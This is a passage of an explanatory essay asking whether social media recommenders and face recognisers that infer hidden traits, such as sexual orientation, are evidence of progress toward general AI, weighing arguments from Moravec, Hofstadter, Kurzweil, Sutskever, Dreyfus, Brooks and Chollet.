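# Inferring hidden traits on social media as evidence of progress toward general AI

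## What the systems do and what is claimed about them

Software on social media can infer facts that people have never stated on it, such as their sexual orientation, political views and personality. Facts like these, which are missing from the data the software works with, are called hidden attributes. Most examples come from recommendation systems, which choose what each user sees, and recognition systems, which identify or classify people and objects in images. Some people take the success of these systems as a sign that researchers are close to general AI, a system that can learn and perform most of the intellectual tasks people can. Others reply that a program can be excellent at finding patterns in one kind of data without being any closer to general AI.

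A personal essay on the site of the agency Manifest gives a typical case. The writer had not entered a sexual orientation on any platform, had not raised the subject with friends or family, and had dated only men. TikTok filled the writer's feed with queer comedians and creators, and the writer credits the algorithm with finding in a few weeks something they had fought for 25 years. The University of Newcastle's *‘Outed’ by the algorithm* (2026) describes interviews by Justin Ellis and colleagues with 20 LGBTQ+ adults in Australia. Several said the algorithm "knew" they were queer before they did. The Advocate's *The first one to know you're gay?* describes one participant, a 25-year-old lesbian who explored her identity by scrolling from a profile without her name or any identifying detail.

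A perceptive friend who guessed such a thing would need some understanding of people. The cases therefore raise the question of whether a program that makes the same guess has some of that understanding too, and whether its success is evidence of how close general AI is. This is separate from whether general AI is close, since someone may expect it within a few years because of what language models can do and still think that a well-targeted video feed is poor evidence for it.

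These stories cannot show how often a feed gets a user's identity wrong, because they leave out straight users who saw the same clips and scrolled on. Everyone Ellis interviewed is LGBTQ+, and Argyle (2024), in *Clocked by the App*, interviewed five people who had discovered part of a queer identity on TikTok. Heggestad, in *Coming Out through Algorithms*, adds that such stories tend to leave out the user's own part in the discovery. The singer Sarah Barrios, for example, posted a song with the line "TikTok made me gay", but in the line before it she says she has always known she wasn't straight.

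### What goes in and what comes out

A recommendation system predicts how a user will respond to items, such as posts or videos, and ranks them accordingly. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code for its own. According to X (2026), the system takes in a user's engagement history (likes, replies, shares and so on) and the list of accounts the user follows. It then gathers candidate posts, about 1,700 of them in the 2025 version that Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined. For each candidate a model estimates the probability that this user will take each of 15 actions, which include liking the post, replying, lingering on it, blocking its author and reporting it. The score is a weighted sum:

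score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Likes and shares have positive weights, blocks and reports have negative weights, and the posts with the highest scores fill the feed. Nobody has to label the training data by hand, because the platform's logs already record what each user did with each post. Engineers adjust the model until its probabilities fit those records. None of the 15 targets the model is trained to predict is a trait of the user.

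The system finds candidates among a vast number of posts by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing users, items or faces, arranged so that similar things get similar numbers. In X's design, one network turns a user's history into an embedding, another does the same for each post, and the system fetches the posts whose embeddings best match the user's. It scores each match with the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With lists of only two numbers, a user at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.74 with a post at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.18 with a post at (0.1, 0.9), so the first post is the better candidate. Nobody decides in advance what the entries stand for. The 2025 code also sorts some 20 million accounts into 145,000 interest communities, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that explains what any of the communities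 means.

Recognition systems take pixels as input. For face recognition, engineers train a neural network on many photographs of many people, adjusting it until two pictures of the same person get nearby embeddings (lists of numbers) and pictures of different people get distant ones. Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) studied two widely used networks in *Beyond Identity*, one that turns a face into 128 numbers and another that turns it into 512. To identify someone, the software compares the new embedding with those it has on file. Object recognition systems usually learn from images that people have labelled with categories, and give a probability for each category.

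### How a trait appears without being a target

Suppose a user pauses over a few clips by a queer comedian. The user's embedding moves toward those of other people who paused over the same clips. Many of those people also watch other queer creators, so more such videos score well and the feed fills up with them. The software can do this without containing the word "gay" anywhere, and it is the user who applies that label after seeing the feed.

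An outsider can extract a trait such as gender or age from users' embeddings if they already know it for some of those users. They train a second, smaller classifier to predict the trait from the embeddings, then apply it to everyone else. *RAID* (2025), a paper on defences against this technique, cites earlier work in which basic models did this successfully with the embeddings that recommenders learn. *Encoded but Exposed* (Beková and Alves, 2026) points out that companies nonetheless often share embeddings with outside firms, and many people assume that numbers no human can read reveal nothing.

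*Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reports using recommendations alone to infer the gender of film-site users with up to 76% accuracy, their age band (out of seven) with 47% and their occupation (out of 21) with 21%. X's code includes a feature that comes closer to labelling people directly. When X switches it on, its language model Grok tags each post as left, right or neutral, and the system can log how many posts of each kind a viewer received. Bekavac and Mayer found no filter or ranking step in the released code that uses the tag.

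Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, measured how much a network learns beyond its assigned task. They trained a small network to tell men from women in photographs of faces, which it did with 90% accuracy. They then trained a second classifier to guess race from the first network's internal numbers. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common group. Accuracy hardly fell when they repeated the test with a gender network trained on faces of only one race. They conjecture that complex training data leads a network to form general features in its early layers, whatever the task, and that these features are also useful for other tasks.

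Face recognition shows the same effect on a larger scale. Terhörst and colleagues could predict 74 of 113 attributes from embeddings made only to establish identity, though for nearly half of those 74, accuracy was high only on the images where their classifier was most confident. The easiest attributes to predict were visible ones, such as hairstyle, beard and glasses. Attributes that aren't visible are harder to predict. In *A megastudy on the predictability of personal information from facial images*, a model using only faces beat random guessing for 82 of 349 personal attributes, about 23%.

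A classifier that beats random guessing may still be poor. Its performance is usually measured by AUC, the probability that it scores a random user who has a trait above a random user who lacks it. An AUC of 80% means that the user with the trait gets the higher score in about 80 of 100 such pairs, while random guessing gives 50%. Accuracy is easier to inflate because it depends on the trait's base rate, the share of the population that has it. If 5% of users have the trait, a program that labels everyone as lacking it is 95% accurate but has an AUC of 50%. A high AUC can also mislead, because telling which of two users has the trait is much easier than finding the 5 in 100 who have it.

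### Narrow and general

All the systems described so far are narrow AI, built for one task or a small family of tasks. General AI (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) would handle most of the intellectual tasks people can, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers disagree about how to define it precisely, mainly over whether to emphasize the range of tasks a system can do or how efficiently it learns.

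Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) reviews this definition along with five rivals. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score systems on ten equally weighted cognitive abilities. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents a scale by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that replaces the categories "narrow" and "general" with five levels.

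François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) similarly distinguishes "can it do X" from "can it learn to do X".

Judging intelligence by breadth or by learning speed has awkward consequences. A large enough collection of narrow skills might pass a test of breadth, and Chen points out that tardigrades and some viruses also cope with very varied environments. Chen objects that judging by learning speed would mean people become less intelligent as they grow up, since children learn better than adults. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human intelligence as the standard altogether, on the ground that human cognition is not general either.

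The choice of standard affects how strongly a recommender's success counts as evidence of progress toward general AI. By the breadth standard, a system that infers one more trait has one more skill, and enough skills might eventually amount to general intelligence. By Chollet's standard, a system that needed behaviour logs from millions of users to learn one skill has learned inefficiently, which counts against it. Chen gives the example of a face-recognition system trained in Japan that also works in Kenya. Such a system has adapted to a new environment, but it still only recognises faces.

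### The argument in premises

The reasoning from these systems to general AI usually goes unstated. Written out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People recognise one another, and read one another's traits, by using their intelligence.
2. Machines now match or beat people at these tasks.
3. A machine that does as well as people at a task requiring intelligence has much of the intelligence people use for it.
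4. So machines are close to general intelligence.

The mental ability people use to read each other may be a specialised one. In *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities*, people who judged personality well on two of three measures also tended to be good at recognising emotions, with correlations of around 0.5 after correction for measurement error. This suggests a social skill, but does not show how much that skill depends on general reasoning. Psychologists have not settled whether a good judge of one kind of trait is a good judge of others, according to *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions*. Chen credits AI with a large step toward human abilities in perception, but treats perception as separate from intelligence.

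There is good evidence that machines match people in particular comparisons. Facebook's DeepFace came close to human accuracy at matching photographs of faces in 2014, and in 2015 Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell reported that a model using Facebook Likes judged personality more accurately than people's friends did. Neither result shows that machines can read people in general, and the record is uneven. The face megastudy, for example, could not predict 267 attributes better than chance. Machines and people also seldom work from the same information. A friend can draw on years of conversation but has no log of which videos a person lingered over.

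The argument depends mostly on the step from equal performance to equal intelligence, which is also the easiest step to doubt. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than almost everyone, but nobody concludes that it has a mathematician's mind. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises Chollet's objection that benchmarks measure skill, and that enough training data can produce skill without any general ability to reason. A friend who guesses a secret can also explain the guess, decide to keep quiet about it and see why the person might be frightened. A system needs none of these abilities to score the next video. Defenders of the argument can answer that recognition also once looked distinctively human, and that machines acquired it by learning from examples, a method with uses far beyond faces.

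### Three claims that the argument might support

"Close to general intelligence" is ambiguous, and people who use the argument often switch between its meanings. The boldest claim is that the feed or the face recogniser is itself generally intelligent. X's published design rules this out for its own ranker, which takes in a user's history and some posts and returns probabilities for 15 actions. The ranker cannot attempt most of the tasks on any list of what a general intelligence should be able to do.

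A more modest claim is that such systems are a step toward general AI, in the sense that their parts or methods go into building it. This is a claim about engineering history, so a narrow system could qualify without being at all intelligent. Methods can also pass in the other direction, from language models to social media feeds. X adapted its current ranking model from the code of Grok-1, a language model, and Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg telling investors that Meta is working on merging language models with its recommenders. A feed that improves this way has benefited from progress toward general AI, but its improvement does not show that it contributed to that progress.

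The claim may also be only that these systems are a sign that general AI will arrive soon, which they could be without being a part or a cause of it. A falling barometer is a useful sign of a storm because barometers fall less often when no storm is coming. Similarly, to be a useful sign, trait inference would have to be less likely, or less accurate, when general AI was still many decades away. If trait inference requires only very large logs and fairly simple statistics, it would appear whether or not general AI was near, and so would tell us little about when general AI will arrive.

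## The case that human-level recognition is a sign of general AI

Several researchers have given reasons to think that human-level recognition takes more than large logs and simple statistics, and so is a sign of general AI. Two of their arguments are based on how hard recognition is. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought perception was the hardest part of intelligence, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that recognising something as simple as a letter was a central problem of AI. The other two arguments, which draw on Ray Kurzweil, Andrew Ng and Ilya Sutskever, are that machines learned recognition in a way that may work for many other tasks, however hard recognition itself is.

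Different facts weaken the case for general AI based on the feat of matching human recognition and the case based on the method used. If engineers find a simple shortcut that matches human recognition, the feat is no longer much evidence of general AI, but the method may still be promising if the shortcut works on other problems. Someone who argues from the method also has no special reason to focus on hidden traits, because a network that learned to tell cats from dogs would support the argument equally well.

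### Perception as the hardest part

In the 1970s, Moravec was using a computer to steer a cart with a camera around Stanford. Programs could already prove theorems and play chess, but he wrote in a 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, that the hardest tasks to automate were those people do most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning. Moravec (1984), in *Robots That Rove*, describes early robots that struggled to see. The first systems with a camera and an arm could sometimes, with luck, find and grab a bright block on a dark table, and they ran on more powerful computers than those used for chess, geometry and calculus. Shakey, a robot from about 1970, took around an hour to find a block and a ramp in a simple scene. Moravec's cart computed for 15 minutes before each metre it moved, so it took about five hours to cross a large room.

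This contrast is now called Moravec's paradox. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the best-known version, from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers can fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it is "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution, since animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. People underrate perception because nearly everyone is superb at it. Moravec called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", which works only because a much older and mostly unconscious knowledge of the world supports it.

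In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) compares human abilities to a landscape that computers are slowly flooding. Arithmetic is in the lowlands, which flooded first. Chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and the peaks are locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. On this map, a program that infers people's traits as well as their friends do is near a peak, so few human abilities can remain beyond computers.

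Moravec also used vision to estimate how much computing power a whole mind would need. A robot vision program spends about 100 instructions on detecting one edge or movement, and the human retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second:

100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up the retina's computation by that factor gives an estimate of 100 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. This scaling is valid only if the rest of the brain does roughly the same kind of work as the retina, at roughly the same efficiency. If it does, a machine that sees as well as a person mostly needs more hardware to do everything else a person can do.

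*The Stanford Cart and the CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1990) recommends solving perception and control for a mobile robot, step by step, as one of the best routes to general AI. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) compares reasoning programs to ripples on the surface of a pool and perception programs to muddy puddles. Moravec thought engineers could deepen the puddles by adding to them but might never fill a pool from the surface down. In his approach, reasoning would come last, borrowed from traditional AI and added on top of a robot's model of the world.

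This argument depends on there being little left to solve once machines can recognise things as well as people do. Moravec's own 1978 list gives a reason to doubt that, because it puts common-sense reasoning among the hard tasks, along with seeing and hearing. The reasoning he thought easy was formal, with fixed rules and a few symbols. A machine could therefore recognise every face on Earth and still lack common-sense reasoning.

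*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* disputes the paradox because nobody has tested it. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The tasks they do study therefore tend to be easy for one and hard for the other. The essay also questions the evolutionary explanation, suggesting that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities beneath it. It points out that people stopped citing vision as an example of the paradox after 2012, when deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) made object recognition much better. The main ideas behind deep learning dated from the 1980s but needed faster chips.

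A defender of Moravec can accept the last point, because Moravec had always blamed slow hardware and in 1978 thought the machines he worked with were between a hundred thousand and a million times too slow. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) amends the evolutionary explanation by arguing that a skill's age does not make it hard to copy unless natural selection also worked on it intensively, as it did on sight and movement. One clue to intense selection is that people differ little in the skill. Almost everybody walks about equally well, while the best mathematicians are many times more productive than ordinary ones. Erdil therefore expected AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and research before the work of plumbers, mechanics and surgeons, and so far mathematics has gone much as he expected.

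That success is a problem for the view that recognition is the sign of general AI. If formal reasoning is the easy part, machines can become very good at it while still being clumsy in a kitchen, and their progress in mathematics doesn't obviously depend on face recognition. The paradox also implies that how hard a task feels to people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. Chess seemed to require a deep mind until a machine won by searching 200 million positions a second. That is a reason to hesitate before being impressed when a video feed's algorithm infers a user's secret.

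Moravec would probably not have counted the feed as perception. He allowed that enormous searches and table lookups can sometimes do the job of the mind's deeper processes, but he regarded such successes as isolated. A feed that draws on the logs of millions of users looks more like one of these than like a robot finding its way through a strange building. An arm on an assembly line meets nearly the same conditions every time, so engineers give it specialised vision that works only there. Moravec preferred mobile robots because they meet too many surprises for such methods to work. Software that matches passport photographs is closer to the assembly-line arm than to a mobile robot.

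### Vision as an "AI-complete" problem

Even if perception is no harder than other abilities, it might be impossible to separate from them. Computer scientists called problems of this sort *AI-complete*. The Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, defines the term as covering any problem whose solution requires a human-level intelligence. Its first example is "The Vision Problem", building a system that can see as well as a person, and its second is understanding and speaking a natural language.

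The term "AI-complete" imitates "NP-complete", from the theory of computation. NP is a class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, even if finding one seems to take far too long. Every problem in NP can be translated into any NP-complete problem, so a fast method for solving one NP-complete problem would be a fast method for all of NP. If vision is AI-complete in a similar sense, solving it would also solve language, planning and common sense.

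Human-level recognition might be a sign of general AI because people use what they know to decide what they see. The computer scientist Oliver Selfridge drew a shape halfway between an H and an A, and put it in the middle of two words. Readers see THE CAT without noticing that the two letters are identical, which they can do only because they know English. Someone who sees a photograph of a man running along a railway platform with a suitcase knows that he is afraid of missing a train, which takes some knowledge of trains, luggage and what people want. According to the Jargon File entry, vision and language look like self-contained modules, but by 2003 every attempt to solve them had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence they seemed to need.

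Hofstadter made the case with the letter A. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written Metafont, a program that draws letters according to adjustable parameters, such as the thickness of a stroke. In *Meta-Font, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics*, Hofstadter argued that no set of parameters can capture the essence of a letter or of any other category that has a meaning. However many parameters a designer provides, someone can draw an A that none of them allows for and that people still recognise at once. He compared this to Kurt Gödel's proof that no consistent list of axioms a computer could write out will yield all the truths of arithmetic. If he is right, recognising an A takes a flexible grasp of what counts as the same thing, and a machine with that grasp would have something very close to thought.

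According to Moravec, good programs could read most printed text by the end of the 1980s, using hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Later programs learned unusual typefaces from examples, and the Post Office was sorting mail with software that read handwriting. *Metamagical Themas, 40 Years Later* (2022) credits Hofstadter with foresight for choosing letter recognition as a critical task, since it was among the first things that modern neural networks did well. It was a good choice, because the methods that solved it went on to solve other problems. But they solved it decades before anyone had a general AI, so recognizing letters did not require the rest of intelligence.

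People who call a task AI-complete assume, though they rarely say so, that a machine can do the task only the way people do it. That assumption failed. Mathematicians have proved that every problem in NP can be translated into any NP-complete problem. Nobody has proved anything similar for vision, and the evidence that it was AI-complete was a long record of failed attempts. Such a record can show that a problem is hard, but not that solving it requires general intelligence.

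Hofstadter could fairly reply that he never meant sorting envelopes. Hofstadter and McGraw (1993), in *Letter Spirit*, describe a project to render all 26 lowercase letters in many different, internally consistent styles. They hoped the program could look at a few letters in a new style and design the rest. To do that, it would need some idea of what makes a letter an A and what makes two letters belong to the same style. Likewise, seeing as well as a person surely includes understanding why a man on a platform is running.

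The reply saves the idea by setting a higher standard for recognition, which the systems people cite don't meet. A machine that could answer any question a person could answer about any scene would be most of the way to general AI, almost by definition, whereas a face recogniser answers a single question about a face. Inferring hidden traits fits the idea even less well, because a feed can detect a user's sexual orientation without any concept of what that is.

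### One method for everything

In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, performs the same basic operation everywhere. Its regions look much alike under a microscope. He suggested that they do different jobs because they have different connections, with one region getting signals from the eyes and another from the ears. If he was right, the brain uses one procedure to learn to see, hear, talk and plan, and engineers who find an equally general procedure may get the rest of intelligence by feeding it different data.

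The most striking evidence comes from experiments in which Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted the nerves from the eyes of young ferrets into the pathway that normally serves hearing. In a normal visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to edges tilted at the same angle, and these groups form an orderly map. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) reports groups of this kind in the hearing region of the rewired ferrets. Bioprocess Online (2000) adds that the cells had formed pinwheel patterns, which the hearing region normally lacks. It also describes a test in which the ferrets could get a reward on one side after a light or on the other side after a sound. They responded to the light as something they had seen, although the signal had gone to the hearing region.

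Genetics also gives some support. Erdil points out that the brain has about 100 trillion connections, so recording the strength of each in a single byte would take 100 terabytes. The human genome holds less than one gigabyte. It can specify the brain's general layout, some instincts and a way of learning, but nearly everything a person knows must come from experience. This shows that the brain relies heavily on learning, though it may have more than one way of learning, since a gigabyte has room for dozens.

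Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, based a theory of the whole mind on the idea. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012) he proposed that the cortex is a hierarchy of about 300 million pattern recognisers that all work in the same way. Those at the bottom respond to features such as the crossbar of an A. Their outputs feed recognisers for whole letters, which feed recognisers for words, and so on up to abstractions such as irony. Signals also run downward. After A, P, P and L, for example, the recogniser for "apple" makes the one for E more likely to fire. On this view, thinking consists of recognising patterns, so a machine that does this well has the main component of a mind.

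This theory uses the term "pattern recognition" very broadly. If it covers irony and planning as well as crossbars, all thinking may be pattern recognition, but a face recogniser demonstrates only the part that deals with faces. The ferret experiments are similarly limited because seeing and hearing are both senses. The cortex may well learn both in the same way and still use something else for long-term planning. The experiments also don't rule out that each region has several built-in programs and switches between them according to its input.

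The case also assumes that artificial networks learn somewhat as the cortex does. Ng, an AI researcher who co-founded Google Brain, has taught the one-algorithm hypothesis to many students and calls it a source of hope. He also says that he doesn't know whether the brain has one learning algorithm or a handful, and that nobody knows what the algorithm is. He thinks progress in narrow AI has led people to believe, wrongly, that general AI must be making similar progress. Sutskever, who helped win the 2012 image-recognition contest that made deep learning famous, told David Beyer in an interview that the resemblance between his networks and the brain is "a faint analogy".

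Engineers can test how general a method is by trying it on another problem, as Sutskever did. In *Ilya Sutskever, 29* (Simonite), he says that what worked for recognising images had also given very good results in translation, and that he expected it to spread further because it makes no assumptions about the nature of the problem. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, had similar hopes in 2015, when Mark Zuckerberg set the company a target of beating people at the main human senses within ten years. In *How Facebook is teaching computers to see* (Higginbotham, 2015), LeCun imagines software that warns users before they post an embarrassing photograph. He explains that it would use image recognition other than face recognition, and that his team would train it differently. The larger aim was to build "machines that understand people" by getting them to understand text, images,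 video and posts.

This version of the argument depends on how well the method works outside vision, so good translations support it better than any amount of success at recognising faces.

### What people do in a fraction of a second

Sutskever also had a reason to expect deep networks to master perception in the first place, which was how quickly people do it. Sutskever, in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, put the argument in numbers in 2015. A neuron in the brain fires at most about 100 times a second, so in a tenth of a second it can fire only about 10 times:

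100 firings per second × 0.1 seconds = 10 steps

A network with 10 layers also works in 10 steps, with many units computing in parallel at each step. A large enough network should therefore be able to do whatever a person can do in a tenth of a second, which includes recognising a face, an object or an emotion. Mitchell quotes a similar rule of thumb from a 2016 article by Ng, who wrote that AI can probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second.

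The argument assumes that an artificial unit can do about as much as a real neuron. Sutskever admits that real neurons may be much more powerful, and calls the conclusion a plausible hypothesis rather than a scientific fact. The argument also shows only that a suitable network exists. Engineers still have to find it by training, which can fail even on a simple puzzle. Sutskever could train a network to decide whether a string of 29 ones and zeros contained an odd number of ones, but he never succeeded with strings of 31. He says training still works on most problems people care about, apparently because their data contain easy patterns that help the network learn harder ones.

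Mitchell objects that Ng's rule vastly underestimates how complex unconscious perception and thought are. A person who sees at a glance why the man on the platform is running draws on years of experience, which timing the glance doesn't measure. Sutskever could reply that a network also gets its experience beforehand, in training, but then it needs data that cover what the person has learned.

Even if the argument is sound, it covers only quick tasks, and general AI would also have to do work that takes people hours or weeks. The argument is a reason to expect machines to master recognition early, whether or not they master slower thinking, so recognition is a weaker sign of those other abilities. Sutskever's solution was to build networks that compute for longer. He told Beyer that models able to take more steps in sequence should be even more successful, because they can express more intricate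 procedures. The argument applies less to social media feeds, which work from a long record of behaviour that no person could take in at a glance.

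## The case that narrow pattern recognition does not imply generality

Sceptics can accept that machines recognise faces and infer traits very well, and still deny that this shows how close general AI is. In 2021 Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, described four mistakes that she thinks make people overconfident about AI. These people believe that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. They expect whatever is easy for people to be easy for machines, contrary to Moravec's paradox. They take words such as "read" and "understand" literally when researchers use them about programs. They also assume that intelligence is all in the brain, so that a machine could have it without a body.

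The point about bodies has held up least well, because language models without bodies now do a far wider range of work than any system did in 2021. The point about the continuum applies most directly to feeds and face recognisers.

### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating any advance on a narrow task as a step along a continuum that ends in general AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus adopted the term, and Mitchell quotes his complaint that on this view "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". She also quotes his brother Stuart, an engineer, who said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

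A monkey that climbs a tree gets closer to the moon, and a taller tree would bring it closer still. But it can't climb past the treetop, and nothing it has learned will help it go further. Similarly, a classifier's AUC on some hidden trait may improve from 70% to 80%, but that score doesn't measure what still separates the classifier from general AI.

Dreyfus thought that what remained was common sense, including the ability to tell what matters in a situation. In *What Computers Can't Do* he discusses the General Problem Solver, an early program by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon that could plan a proof in logic by ignoring some details, solving the simpler problem and using that solution as a guide. Dreyfus objected that the programmers, not the machine, had decided which details to ignore and had therefore already done the part that needed insight. Similarly, engineers chose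 the 15 actions that the model behind X's feed predicts.

The comparison with the monkey is imperfect because we know roughly how far away the moon is, and so that no tree reaches it, but nobody knows how far away general AI is or which methods will stop working on the way. The first-step fallacy is therefore a good objection to inferring from a single success that general AI is near, but it can't show that the success was not a step toward it.

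### Performance and competence

In MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, explained why people make this inference so readily. A visitor to a foreign city who gets sensible directions from a stranger will assume that the stranger also knows how to pay on the bus. The visitor has seen a performance (success at one task) and infers a competence (a wider ability). This usually works with people. Someone who says a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far people can throw one and whether a three-month-old could play. The image-labelling software of 2017 could produce the same caption but answer none of those questions.

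General-purpose models can now answer all of these questions, so Brooks's example is out of date. His distinction still holds, because no one could tell from the caption alone which kind of system had written it. People know that the newer models have wider competence because they have asked them the further questions. A face recogniser at a border can't be asked further questions. It reports only how similar two faces are, whereas an officer who matches a traveller to a passport photograph might also notice that the traveller is ill or is with a frightened child.

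People can also underestimate a machine's competence. In a later post, *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks wrote that language models "cannot reason at all", and that calling what they do a different kind of reasoning leads to bad predictions about how well they will work. Language models have since solved research problems in mathematics. Whether or not this counts as reasoning, anyone who relied on Brooks's claim would have underestimated what the models could do.

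The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar distinction at a 2021 workshop, though he called the narrow skill "competence". *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises his talk. For Dennett, even insect larvae are competent at tasks whose purpose they don't understand, while intelligence is knowing "what to do when you don't know what to do", which means choosing well among many possible strategies when no single one is enough. At the same workshop, David Krakauer, who studies complex systems, was more willing to call competence in a narrow domain intelligent. A video feed may well be intelligent in that sense, but calling it so would imply nothing about what else it can do.

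### Names that assume the answer

The language people use about machines encourages the same leap. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised colleagues for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called *wishful mnemonics*. Mitchell quotes his remedy, which is for the programmer to rename the main loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You* repeats one of McDermott's examples, a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking the symbol HAPPINESS to the symbol STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer changes the second name to G1073, the program works exactly as before, but it no longer seems to contain any knowledge of happiness.

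The same test works on "TikTok knew I was gay". In McDermott's style, the sentence becomes "the model predicted that this user would keep watching videos in group G1073", which describes what the software did without suggesting that it had a belief about anyone. The word "recognise" can mislead in the same way. A person who recognises an old classmate remembers who she is and perhaps how they fell out, while face recognition software finds that two lists of numbers are close together.

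Mitchell makes the same complaint about the names of tests. Machines had beaten human scores on benchmarks such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and newspapers reported that computers were becoming better readers than people. She thinks those tests covered only very limited versions of the abilities they were named after, and that machines could pass many of them through shortcuts, meaning statistical cues that give the right answer without the skill.

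However, renaming cannot settle whether a system understands something. A description of a person's brain that mentioned only the firing of numbered cells would also lack the word "knows", even though the person knows things. The test removes a bad reason for crediting a program with understanding, and anyone who still makes that claim needs a better reason.

### Skill that data can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at chess is good evidence of a person's general intelligence because a strong player must have learned the game, and the ability used to learn chess can be used to learn many other things. Developers can give a machine the same skill in other ways, by building in their own knowledge of the task or by adding more training data.

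Chollet illustrates this with a program that is essentially a large table of situations and the right response to each. Given a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and uses the same response. With enough entries, it could master any video game, because developers can generate as many examples of play as they like. Each new entry improves its score without improving its ability to handle situations unlike those in the table.

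OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

This is why Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The definition accounts for prior knowledge, experience, and how much new situations differ from old ones. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks they could not have prepared for, the one that ends up with more skill is the more intelligent.

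His formal version distinguishes an *intelligent system* from the *skill program* it produces, which people usually treat as the same thing. The intelligent system goes through training situations, receives feedback and produces the skill program. The evaluation then freezes the skill program and tests it alone on new situations. For a neural network, the training procedure counts as the intelligent system and the finished network as the skill program. A face recogniser installed at an airport is a skill program, and its accuracy on faces measures its skill. To find out how intelligent the training procedure is, someone would have to give it other things to learn and record how much data it needed.

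Chollet also classifies systems by how far they can generalize beyond their experience. A program that tells cats from dogs in pictures it has never seen shows *local generalization*, because it handles new examples of a familiar task. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would show *broad generalization*. People show *extreme generalization*, because they can take on tasks that share only abstract features with what they have done before. Matching unfamiliar faces, or predicting what a new user will watch, is local generalization. In 2019 Chollet placed all of deep learning at that level, though he allowed that methods derived from it might one day generalize further.

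Learning efficiency matters because a general AI must also be able to handle unfamiliar tasks, for which there is no data to buy. Someone who wants to know when machines will be able to do most intellectual work may still not care how much data they needed, as long as companies can keep buying data to train new skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes a middle position, doubting that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning but accepting that efficient learning is one manifestation of it.

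Chollet designed a set of puzzles called ARC to measure efficiency. They assume only knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be added. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on these puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000, which accuracy scores alone would not show. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure only a talent for one class of abstract puzzle. If so, ARC would have the same fault that Chollet finds in chess.

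### Separate scores for performance and generality

We can separate skill from generality without adopting Chollet's definition. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed a grid called "Levels of AGI", which has separate ratings for how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it performs on. They judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it works internally. Their examples date from 2023, and language models have improved a great deal since.

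| Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None in 2023 |
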